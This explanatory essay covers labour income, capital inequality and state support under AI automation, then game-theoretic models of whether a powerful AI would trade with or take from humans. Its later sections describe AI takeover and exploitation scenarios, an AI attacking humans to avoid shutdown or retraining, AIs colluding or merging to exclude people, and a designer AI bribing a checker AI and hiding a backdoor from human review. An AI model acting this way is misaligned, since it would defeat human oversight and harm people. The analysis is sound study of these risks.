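Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks some customers might still pay for human work. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Automation can't increase the number of people, so their work could stay scarce even if most other things became plentiful. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution, when cheaper goods left customers with more to spend on services.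 Imas offers this as a scenario to test, not a forecast, because economists have little data on what people would buy as they got richer.

Trammell shows how weak the preference for human work could be. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human services, and suppose that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Nobody needs the human services to live well. But there are only so many people, so *L* stays fixed while *K* grows, and prices depend on how much one more unit of each would add. If *L* is 1, the labour share works out as follows:

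| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Value of one more machine-made unit | Value of one more human unit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

People at the bottom of the table have so many machine-made goods that another one is almost worthless to them. They spend nearly all their money on concerts, sport and other things they want humans to provide.

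Trammell thinks standard models underrate this possibility because they treat all output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into new machines. In these models, labour keeps a high share of income only if making machines also requires people. But customers might want human musicians without caring who built the factory. Automating the factory would even help the musicians, because it would make other goods plentiful sooner.

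Even so, Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, because many things besides human services may stay scarce. Suppose we add land to the formula, in the same fixed quantity as human services, and people value it twice as much. Landowners then end up with two-thirds of spending, and labour can't get more than a third, however plentiful machine-made goods become.

Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable however many of them there are. Machines may keep inventing things that people want, such as treatments for ageing, whereas Trammell's formula puts a ceiling on the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. People also have limited time, and someone who spends an evening at a human concert gives up machine-made entertainment that may be far better in every other way. As the alternatives improve, people may want less of each other's work even if they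 can easily afford it.

Labour's share of income could also be a misleading guide to most people's wages. Trammell points out that the share might stay noticeable only because of what a few star entertainers earn, while everyone else's wages shrink relative to the economy.

Patel raises a different objection in his interview with Imas, which is that only humans care whether a human makes their coffee. Machines that build factories and do research can trade with each other without buying anything from people, but people will want to buy things from the machines. Patel therefore expects the human economy to shrink as a share of the whole.

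Wages in the relational sector would then depend on how much capital people own. Suppose people spend half of their income on each other's services and half on machine-made goods. For each dollar they receive from capital, they spend 50 cents on services, which becomes other people's wages. Those people spend 25 of the 50 cents on services, and so on, until the original dollar has supported one dollar of wages. Total wages would therefore equal people's income from capital, so if that income were 2% of world output, wages would be another 2%. If people owned nothing, they could not replace the money they spent on machine-made goods unless the machines' owners wanted to buy something from them.

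Governments could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Korinek is fairly hopeful, and his slides on the Bank of England's website show a fast-growing AI economy beside a "much more prosperous human economy" if things go well.

### Living on capital

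If wages mattered less, the distribution of property would matter more. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, an extra hammer is worth less and labor is worth more, so workers gain as the rich accumulate capital. But they think he is probably right about the future, because machines that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality.

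Suppose all capital earns 20% a year. Most people spend half their return and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 10% a year. Some owners reinvest everything.

| After | Wealth of people who spend half the return | Wealth of those who reinvest it all | First as a fraction of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.6 times larger | 6.2 times larger | 42% |
| 20 years | 6.7 times larger | 38 times larger | 18% |
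| 40 years | 45 times larger | 1,470 times larger | 3% |

Someone who starts with $100,000 can spend $10,000 in the first year. After 20 years they have about $673,000 and can spend $67,000 a year. If prices stay the same, their standard of living rises a lot. But to buy land, they have to bid against owners whose wealth has grown almost six times as much as theirs.

How much this matters depends on how many owners reinvest everything. If these owners start with 1% of all capital, they own about 5% after 20 years, 25% after 40 and 65% after 60. They could be companies, patient families or, if the law let them own property, AIs. In his own summary of the essay, Patel describes the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

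A 20% return is far above today's, but Korinek and Suh's simulations produce comparable figures. Once machines can do everything, the simulated economy grows by 18% a year. Capital earns 40% after wear and tear, and households spend a little over half of that return. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the return is only 8.3%.

Unequal returns could set some savers back as much as spending would. A saver who earned 10% and spent nothing would fall behind just as fast as one who earned 20% and spent half of that return. In an interview summarised in Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell describes how private investments are already concentrating wealth. He also expects inheritance to matter much more and thinks poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour has been one of the main reasons to invest in poor countries, and it would matter little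 to investors who didn't need workers.

Trammell and Patel propose a progressive global tax on capital as more or less the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to how the argument fits together. He kept losing track of its parts, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

Ignoring wear and tear can make capital look more rewarding than it is. If AI chips earn 50% of their value a year but lose 30% of it, their owners have only 20% to spend or reinvest. It also makes labour's share look smaller. If an economy produces 100, pays workers 10 and needs 40 to replace worn-out machines, workers receive 10% of output but about 17% of the 60 left after replacement.

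Today, workers can end up paying part of a tax on capital, because the tax leads to fewer machines and therefore lower wages. This objection to the tax would be weaker after full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage then doesn't depend on the number of machines, so the tax would slow growth without cutting pay. The tax would have to be worldwide, because owners could otherwise move their capital to a country that didn't tax it.

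Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economists who debate AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One important assumption here is that human owners would keep their property once AIs were strong enough to take it.

### Living on support from the state

Anyone who owned too little to live on would need state support. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario for 2030, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the lost income of office workers and professionals. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its pension and health programmes for older people. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off than without AI.

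Support would be harder to afford if AI replaced many workers without adding much output. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which GDP rises by only 7%, machines are slow to build, and AI does most of its work without people. Restoring the same group's income would then take 84% of the gains.

Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Both are affordable if AI adds enough output, but a state might not choose to pay for them.

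Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubt that states would keep serving people they no longer needed. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so officials have reason to listen to people who could strike, leave, protest or refuse to obey. They would have less reason to listen if AI systems did the work and taxes on those systems paid for the state. If machines also did the policing, protests would be easier to ignore. Companies that profited from AI could spend some of the money lobbying for rules that suited them. People could lose their influence in this way without any AI seizing power.

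Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar problem "the intelligence curse" (2025), after the resource curse that some economists see in countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that can fund itself with oil revenue doesn't need a productive population, so it has less reason to pay for schools or tolerate opposition. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere, because it would give them income that didn't depend on people.

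Norway is an obvious counterexample. It saves its large oil revenue in a public fund and remains a democracy with generous public services. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests only that strong institutions can survive a windfall. Economists also disagree about how much of the trouble in other oil states is due to oil.

Pensions are another reason to doubt that states help only the people they need. Most retired people do no paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them. Retired people vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. But most pensioners used to work, and many have children who still do. No large country has yet had to support a population that had never worked, never would, and was not needed to run its economy or army.

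A much richer state could also support everyone at little cost. In the extreme scenario, transfers of 9% of GDP come out of an economy that is 32% larger, and later growth could make the same payments trivial. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about whether a government would want to provide that support. A government that didn't care about its citizens could spend even a small sum on something else.

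Timing may matter most. Even in the extreme scenario, workers still receive 45% of US income in 2030, so the state would still depend heavily on their taxes and labour. In Restrepo's long run, it would depend on neither. Before then, voters could use their leverage to turn government support into property, such as a stake for every citizen in a public fund that owns AI companies. Parliaments can cut a benefit in any annual budget, but courts usually make a shareholding harder to confiscate. However, a state that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or labour might also be able to ignore its courts.

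## Why would a much stronger AI trade rather than take?

Shares are worth little to someone who can't stop a stronger party from taking them. Some economists and legal scholars think a stronger AI might still leave people their property, even if it cared nothing for them, because it would gain more by trading with them than by robbing them. They disagree about how strong the AI could become before that stopped being true.

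Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, concentrate on AIs of moderate power. Such an AI is too capable for humans to control reliably, but it could still lose a war against them. In their prisoner's dilemma, each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

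Humans could attack an AI without violence by shutting it down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and a company may have ordinary commercial reasons to do any of these. For example, if an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%.

Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. Its payoff is 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans leave it alone, and 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

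A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Companies could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI would then get 1,500 by obeying, which is more than it would get from a war, and humans would get 3,500. But this result depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey. Humans would need more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would give the AI a reason to attack. These add up to more than 3,999, so no division would satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to repeal the law, since everything it gave the AI would be taken from them.

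### Many small deals

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, rather than relying on a peace treaty that no court would be left to enforce after one side had destroyed the other. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who harmed it. Otherwise, people could threaten it to get whatever terms they liked.

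Each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither successfully attacks the other, which would end the relationship. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

That calculation treats a deal in the distant future as if it were worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but it could mean that no number was enough. If an AI values each deal at 99.9% of the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3,000. To prefer trading, it must value each deal at no less than 99.94% of the one before. With a thousand deals a year, it only has to value next year's gains at about 55% of this year's. With one deal a year, it would have to value them at 99.94%, which would take extraordinary patience.

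Salib and Goldstein also set the attacker's total at 5,000 even if it has already earned thousands by trading. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier gains, so only the prospect of future trade would deter it. If an AI expected humans to have nothing left to sell after another 100 deals, it would give up 300 by attacking and gain 5,000. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by assuming that trading has no fixed end.

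Even if both sides could keep trading for a long time, each may attack because it expects the other to. Suppose 2,000 more deals would be worth a total of 6,000 to each side. The AI then does better by trading only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to trade too. If those deals were worth 5,001 in total, it would have to be 99.9% sure, and if they were worth 14,000, a 10% chance would be enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early. Humans could make a weak AI work for them, so paying it instead would show that they meant to keep trading.

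There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to become vastly stronger than the other. By contrast, the United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them as its power grew.

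### When the AI needs nothing from people

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if an AI can defeat humanity at almost no cost and has nothing to gain from trade. They write of AIs that powerful, "We are dead either way." An AI might want to buy land or metals from people, but once it had bought all the land and metals, people would need to sell it their labor for trade to continue.

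The proposal also fails in the case that worries Noah Smith, where AI is limited by energy or another resource people need to live. Salib and Goldstein expect this to become less likely as AIs grow more capable, because a very capable AI could build fusion reactors and would then run short of computing power instead. But an AI that could build fusion reactors could presumably build chip factories too, and those would need more energy.

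The destruction a war would cause might restrain an AI that didn't need to trade. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% on average. Any peaceful division that gave both sides more than 40% would be better for both. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect 79.2% from a war and humans could expect 0.8%. A peaceful division could then leave humans with anything from 0.8% to 20.8%. If the war would destroy only 1% of resources, humans could get at most about 2%.

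Humans could make sure that war would harm an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. This would set the AI back a great deal, while people could get by with older computers.

Granting AIs rights might also make them more dangerous. An AI with an income could buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from buying weapons or influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Courts could fine an AI that broke these rules, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose.

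They argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall. War is practically certain in their model without rights, so at worst, granting rights would only delay it. But if humans could have kept the AI under control for another ten years without granting it rights, the income it earned with rights during those years might allow it to win.

### If humans can still punish theft

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more optimistic about very powerful AIs in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. He works through four situations, most of them progressively worse for humans.

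At first, humans can punish theft. The superintelligence decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, humans decide whether to punish it. It gains most by stealing and going unpunished, but it would rather buy the zinc than steal it and be punished. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft.

Humans will punish a theft only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a thief takes zinc worth 10 to them, and recovering it and punishing the thief costs 3, the threat of punishment is believable. If the zinc is worth only 2, it isn't. Thompson expects humans to tolerate some small thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. But a superintelligence that stole 2 at a time would have taken 40 after twenty thefts. To stop it, humans would have to spend more on punishing a single theft than they lost from it.

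### If humans can leave

Next, Thompson assumes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each superintelligence controls its own territory and can take whatever it likes from the people there. If one takes too much, people can move to a rival's territory.

The superintelligence can take everything at once and gain *S*, after which people leave and it gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount, *T*, in every period, and people stay. Its choice depends on its discount factor, *δ*, which is the value it puts today on 1 unit in the next period. If *δ* is 0.9, it values 100 units next period as much as 90 now.

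Taking everything is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, which adds up to

*S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

Taking a moderate amount in every period is worth

*T*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that restraint is at least as good if *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δs*. Rearranging this gives

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the threshold is 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.75 gets 160 in total from restraint and 130 from taking everything, so it holds back. With a discount factor of 0.5, it gets 80 from restraint and 110 from taking everything, so it takes everything.

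The superintelligence never pays for zinc in this model. Thompson assumes that it gains more by taking what it still can after people flee than by buying at the market price. People stay and lose 40 every period because they would lose even more by leaving.

Thompson compares his model to the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory of local government, in which towns compete for residents. But people moving between towns can usually take their savings with them, while people fleeing a superintelligence couldn't take a zinc mine. If the superintelligence had already taken everything else, they might have no means of travelling. They would also need a rival AI that treated newcomers better, perhaps because it wanted less zinc. If the AIs agreed not to compete for people, there would be nowhere better to go. The model also relies on the AIs respecting each other's territory, which might require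 property rules that didn't cover humans.

### If humans can't leave

In the third situation, one superintelligence rules everyone. It might tax people instead of taking everything, because people who expect to lose whatever they make will make less. The economist Mancur Olson used this idea to explain why a bandit who settles down to rule a village will tax it instead of robbing it and moving on.

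The formula is the same as before, but *s* is now small because people have stopped producing much, and *T* is the tax. With the same numbers, the superintelligence taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.67.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But it could still lose its territory to a rival or a newer system. Suppose it would value next period's income at 95% of this period's if it were sure of receiving it, but thinks it has only a 60% chance of still being in charge. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, which is below the threshold, so it may seize what it can now instead of preserving future income.

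Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the near future, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that was already powerful would take everything. The proposal could still reduce the danger overall if it made AIs much less likely to become powerful.

A patient superintelligence might even limit its own power to take what people produce. Suppose people who fear arbitrary seizures produce 100 and lose 40. If they trusted a promise never to take more than 30%, they might produce 150, and the superintelligence would collect 45 instead of 40. It would have to keep the promise for years before people believed it, and nobody could enforce the promise.

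Thompson counts people who live under such a tax as having avoided catastrophe. But he also quotes a warning from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that humans could end up "permanently disempowered". That would fairly describe people who had to pay whatever tax a superintelligence chose and could neither leave nor resist. The model gives reasons to expect survival, but it doesn't guarantee people any say in how they live, or much comfort, since the tax could leave them with only just enough to make working worthwhile.

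### If the AI has only one chance to take

In Thompson's last situation, the superintelligence can take from people only once, perhaps because many AIs want the same zinc and none can be sure of keeping it. The superintelligence then gains nothing by preserving people's future output, so it will take any surplus it finds. People respond by producing only what they need. This leaves so little to steal that the superintelligence would rather leave them alone or pay them in advance for zinc.

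Let *E* be what the superintelligence gains by buying the zinc, *I* what it gains by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, and *β* its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if *βE* ≥ *I*, or

*β* ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 50 and *I* is 30, the threshold is 0.6. If the superintelligence finds something better to do elsewhere and *I* rises to 45, the threshold is 0.9. Once *I* reaches 50, even a very patient superintelligence won't pay.

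Thompson bases this model on Peter Leeson's 2007 study of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Armed middlemen could easily have robbed villages in the interior, but the villagers kept little worth stealing. The middlemen instead gave them goods on credit and came back later to collect ivory, rubber and other products the villagers had since gathered.

The arrangement is harder to sustain if many AIs want the same zinc, because an AI that pays for it might find that another has already stolen it. With a 50% chance of losing the zinc, the expected gain from buying it falls from 50 to 25. The superintelligence would get 30 by ignoring people, so it won't buy the zinc.

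People must also have a reason to deliver the zinc. In Thompson's model, they deliver it because the superintelligence would otherwise take what little they have. But he leaves out the effort of producing it, which might be enough to make people break their promise. They would also be wise to ask for a payment that the superintelligence couldn't take back, such as medical treatment.

A superintelligence that could take anything might also force people to work. West central Africa was the largest source of captives for the Atlantic slave trade, and keeping less ivory couldn't protect a village's people from capture. Thompson thinks that enslavement fits naturally into his models. Enslaved people too would avoid the worst outcome, in the sense that an owner who wants them to keep working has a reason to keep them alive, though few people who hope humanity can stay in a coalition with AI have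 this in mind.

### If machines can replace the taxpayers

A superintelligence will spare people for the sake of future taxes only if it can't get more from their land and energy in some other way. Thompson relies on comparative advantage here, arguing that a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than running zinc mines. But that doesn't address Yudkowsky's objection about the land and energy that keep people alive.

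Thompson's superintelligent monopolist can trade, tax or steal. Suppose it can also replace people with machines. In the first period, it takes the same 100 as before but spends 150 on removing people and building the machines, for a net loss of 50. In each later period, the machines produce 60 after running costs. The table shows the total value of each choice to the superintelligence, with the other numbers unchanged.

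| Discount factor | Tax people | Take everything | Replace people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 10 | Take everything |
| 0.75 | 160 | 130 | 130 | Tax people |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 490 | Replace people |

Taxing people is now the superintelligence's best choice only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.82. A less patient superintelligence robs them, and a more patient one pays the initial cost of replacing them.

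If *K* is the cost of replacing people and *M* is what the machines produce in each later period, replacement is better than taxation when

(1 − *δ*)(*S* − *K*) + *δM* > *T*.

As *δ* approaches 1, the first part goes to zero and the condition becomes *M* > *T*. A sufficiently patient superintelligence will therefore replace people whenever machines would bring in more than the tax does, whatever the upfront cost.

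Machines could be worth more to the superintelligence than people even if they produced far less. Suppose people produce 100 each period and machines would produce 60. The superintelligence collects only 40 from people, because they need some of their output to live on and won't work unless they can keep enough of it. It would keep all 60 from the machines.

If machines could produce only 30, a patient superintelligence would keep taxing people. But machines are likely to improve, so the superintelligence might tax people for decades and then replace them. Mohseni argues more generally that the gains from trade with humans disappear as AI stops needing humans.

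Sabotage could protect people if it went on long enough. If survivors could destroy 25 of the machines' output in every period, replacement would bring in only 35, and a patient superintelligence would prefer the tax. A single act of destruction would matter much less to it, because it could spread the loss over a very long future.

Replacement also weakens the other protections. Rival AIs with similar machines would have little use for refugees. Refusing to produce zinc would put no pressure on a superintelligence that wanted the land under the mine. Punishment can make seizing the land unprofitable even if the AI has no use for people, so it could still work, but only while humans are strong enough to carry it out.

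A superintelligence with more land and energy than it could use would not need to clear people away. It could build its machines elsewhere and keep collecting the tax. Yudkowsky doubts that it would ever have that much.

### An AI that fears its own creations

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a reason why an AI would show restraint even if people were useless to it. He starts with Piccione and Rubinstein's model, in which the strong take what they like from the weak, and adds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It has no power at first, but it can use resources to become stronger and then take what weaker agents own. If every increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps getting stronger until it owns everything.

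Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. To gain power, the paperclip AI would have to create one that specialised in gaining power. That AI would be stronger than its creator and would want only more power. It would take everything the paperclip AI had, and nobody would make any more paperclips. This is the same problem that humans face with AI, and the paperclip AI would foresee it and decide not to create the power-seeking AI.

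The paperclip AI could still create AIs to do research, because they would have no power to take its resources. Gans argues that these research AIs wouldn't create a power-seeking AI either, for the same reason the paperclip AI wouldn't. With no way to take resources by force, the paperclip AI would have to trade for them, and he concludes that its existence couldn't make humans worse off. That conclusion is too strong, because an AI that outbids a tenant for land can leave the tenant homeless even if the landlord is happy with the deal.

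The argument also depends on the paperclip AI being certain to lose control of any power-seeking AI it creates. Suppose it could make 100 paperclips by trading. If it created a power-seeking AI instead, it would make a million if it kept control and none if it lost control. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would take the risk if its chance of keeping control were better than 1 in 10,000.

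An AI that creates another AI might improve its chances of controlling it by giving it a more limited goal, such as gathering a certain amount of resources and handing them over. Gans doubts this would work, because the new AI could never be certain it had enough power to do its job. It would keep gathering more and might refuse to let its creator switch it off.

An AI might also be able to make itself stronger without creating a separate agent, while keeping its original goal. Gans says his paper can't settle whether this is possible, and accepts that the danger of a complete takeover returns if it is. Thompson assumes, more pessimistically, that a superintelligence could control any agents it created.

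Even if Gans is right about what a paperclip AI would choose to create, people might create a power-seeking AI themselves. A government might build one to defeat its rivals, and could easily be less careful than the paperclip AI.

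## Can AIs cooperate with each other and leave humans out?

Rivalry between AIs protected people in some of the earlier models. When two AIs had to bid against each other for human help, the humans got the full 12, and Thompson's superintelligences held back because people could flee to a rival. Neither protection would last if the AIs could make deals with each other.

Yudkowsky expects that AIs could cooperate with each other and leave humans out. On MIRI's website, he writes that in his example of twenty superintelligences, the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is for them to cooperate without us. They could check each other's code before agreeing to anything, which we couldn't do reliably.

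The computer engineer Wei Dai reaches a similar conclusion in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which responds to Hanson's advice to rely on law. Hanson argues that human retirees are safe because the machines need law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law covers the retirees. Dai thinks AIs might instead combine their goals and become a single agent, which would not need law. If so, working to preserve human legal institutions would probably achieve nothing.

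Both arguments depend on transaction costs. In the original coalition example, including humans raised the total by only 2. If negotiating with humans and checking that they kept their word cost the AIs more than 2, the AIs would do better without them. Humans would still have the 10 they could make alone, unless the AIs seized it. That is the main danger for humans, because AIs that can trust each other can also attack together.

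### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a simple model of how reading code could create trust. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma that two players face only once. With typical numbers, the payoffs are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | 1 each |

As with Salib and Goldstein's humans and AIs, self-interest leads both players to defect, and each gets 1.

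Now suppose each player submits a computer program that will make the choice, and each program can read the other's text first. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the texts match and both get 3. If one player submits anything else, Tennenholtz's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 at most. Neither player can gain by switching, so they cooperate even though they will never meet again and no court will punish cheating.

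The same idea works with any number of players. Everyone submits a program that contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the programs' texts match, everyone follows the plan. If one player's text is different, the others hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force on it. Tennenholtz proves that players can sustain any feasible plan this way, as long as it gives each of them at least that lowest payoff.

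This result doesn't favour leaving humans out. When the AIs can seize the humans' 10, they can force the humans' payoff down to 0, so some possible agreements leave humans with nothing, but others let them keep all 10. Tennenholtz considers only one player switching programs at a time, whereas the core allows A and B to leave together, which is why humans could get no more than 5 there. Yudkowsky needs a further reason to think that AIs would choose an agreement that excludes us.

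People could also use Tennenholtz's program, since anyone can check whether two files are identical. It is harder to make a short program control everything that matters. A few lines of code could release a payment when an AI delivers a vaccine, but they wouldn't stop the AI from seizing the laboratory a month later. Two AIs might be able to bind themselves more completely if each could show the other all the code that determines its behaviour.

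Requiring identical text is also fragile, because an extra space in one program would make both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent would do against it. It can find this out by simulating the opponent, which may in turn be simulating it. Suppose the probability is 5%. Two copies will simulate each other for about 20 steps on average before one cooperates without simulating further. Every earlier step copies that choice, so both cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of 1.2 against Oesterheld's program, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

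### When language models try it

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand such programs. They asked the models whether each of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for 10 rounds in a row against an opponent that always cooperated. They removed comments and disguised the names of the strategies so that the models had to work from the logic. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled all the other names in the code.

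Even an imperfect reading of another program could make cooperation worthwhile. If a program that looks cooperative really does cooperate 88% of the time, cooperating with it earns 2.64 on average, compared with 1 from mutual defection. However, nobody had written these programs to fool a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents, all running on the Chinese model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing a 10-round game. After each game, the agents looked at the results and each other's code and wrote new programs. A full run had ten games. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive their opponents where it helped.

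The programs relied on reading each other's code mostly in the first game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that responded to how the opponent had played. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent became more common. The population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

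Cooperation did worse in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. Agents that only maximised their own score displaced both of the other types.

Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperation would win. We can also learn little about exclusion from the experiment, because each game had only two players and neither was human. Yudkowsky's argument is about code that humans can't follow, but the agents were reading short Python programs that a human programmer could also have read.

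### Reading a mind

A neural network is much harder to read than a Python program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and the network itself can't necessarily predict its behaviour from them. Giving one AI access to another's numbers might be like giving one person a scan of another's brain. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies, but approximate interpretation leaves room for deception.

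*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to read. Or two AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent them.

To use a joint successor, the AIs would first agree on its goals. Each would check the design and watch the construction, and then both would hand over their resources. After that, the successor would carry out the deal and neither original AI could back out. People could receive the same offer, but the supplement argues that they would lack the skill to propose a trustworthy design or to tell a fair design from one that would cheat them.

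AIs could have the same problem with each other, since each would have a reason to hide a back door in the successor. In the coalition example, an AI makes 40 alone and gets 50 from an even split with the other AI. If being cheated would leave it with nothing, it should agree only if it thinks the chance of being cheated is below 20%. Humans have 10 to lose and can get at most 12, so they would need that chance to be below about 17%, and they would be much worse than the AIs at estimating it.

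An AI checking a design for a back door may be no cleverer than the AI hiding one. It must rule out every possible trick, while the other AI needs only one that works. But the two AIs could agree to reject any design that is hard to check.

People might try to make up for their own weakness by using one AI to inspect another. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail with sufficiently capable AIs. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check designs from an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can promise half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that promise, it has a reason to approve them. Or the designer could hide in a design the code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker would recognize what the code does, but people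 would see nothing wrong.

The example assumes that both AIs are already working against people. A checker acting in its users' interests would report the offer. Better tools for reading neural networks would make it easier to ensure that the checker does this, and could also let people join deals that would otherwise be open only to AIs.

### Merging goals

If two AIs merge, they no longer have to trust each other. The simplest way to merge is to build an AI that maximises a weighted sum of their goals,

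*w* × *U*_A + (1 − *w*) × *U*_B,

where *U*_A and *U*_B measure how well each original AI's goal is met, and *w* is the weight on A's goal.

Suppose each AI's satisfaction is the square root of the fraction of resources spent on its goal, so extra resources matter less the more its goal already gets. If the merged AI weights A and B equally, it spends half on each goal. If it gives A a weight of two-thirds, it spends 80% on A's goal and 20% on B's. The AIs have to bargain over the weight only once.

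With equal weights, each gets a satisfaction of √0.5, or about 0.71. If they fought instead, with an even chance of winning and a fifth of all resources destroyed, each could expect 0.5 × √0.8, or about 0.45.

People could have a weight in the sum too, but nobody has written down what humanity wants in a form that an AI could add to its own goal. People also couldn't easily check that the merged AI had given them the weight it promised. And they would remain separate agents after the merger, free to change their minds or resist, whereas the original AIs would have handed everything over to their successor.

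*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) shows that a weighted sum of two AIs' utilities doesn't always work as the goal of a merged AI. In its example, one AI gets 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another wants 60% staples, so they can't both succeed. Suppose a merged AI would have a 98% chance of reaching the paperclip target or a 97% chance of reaching the staple target. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Weighting staples heavily enough to change that would make the paperclip AI refuse instead.

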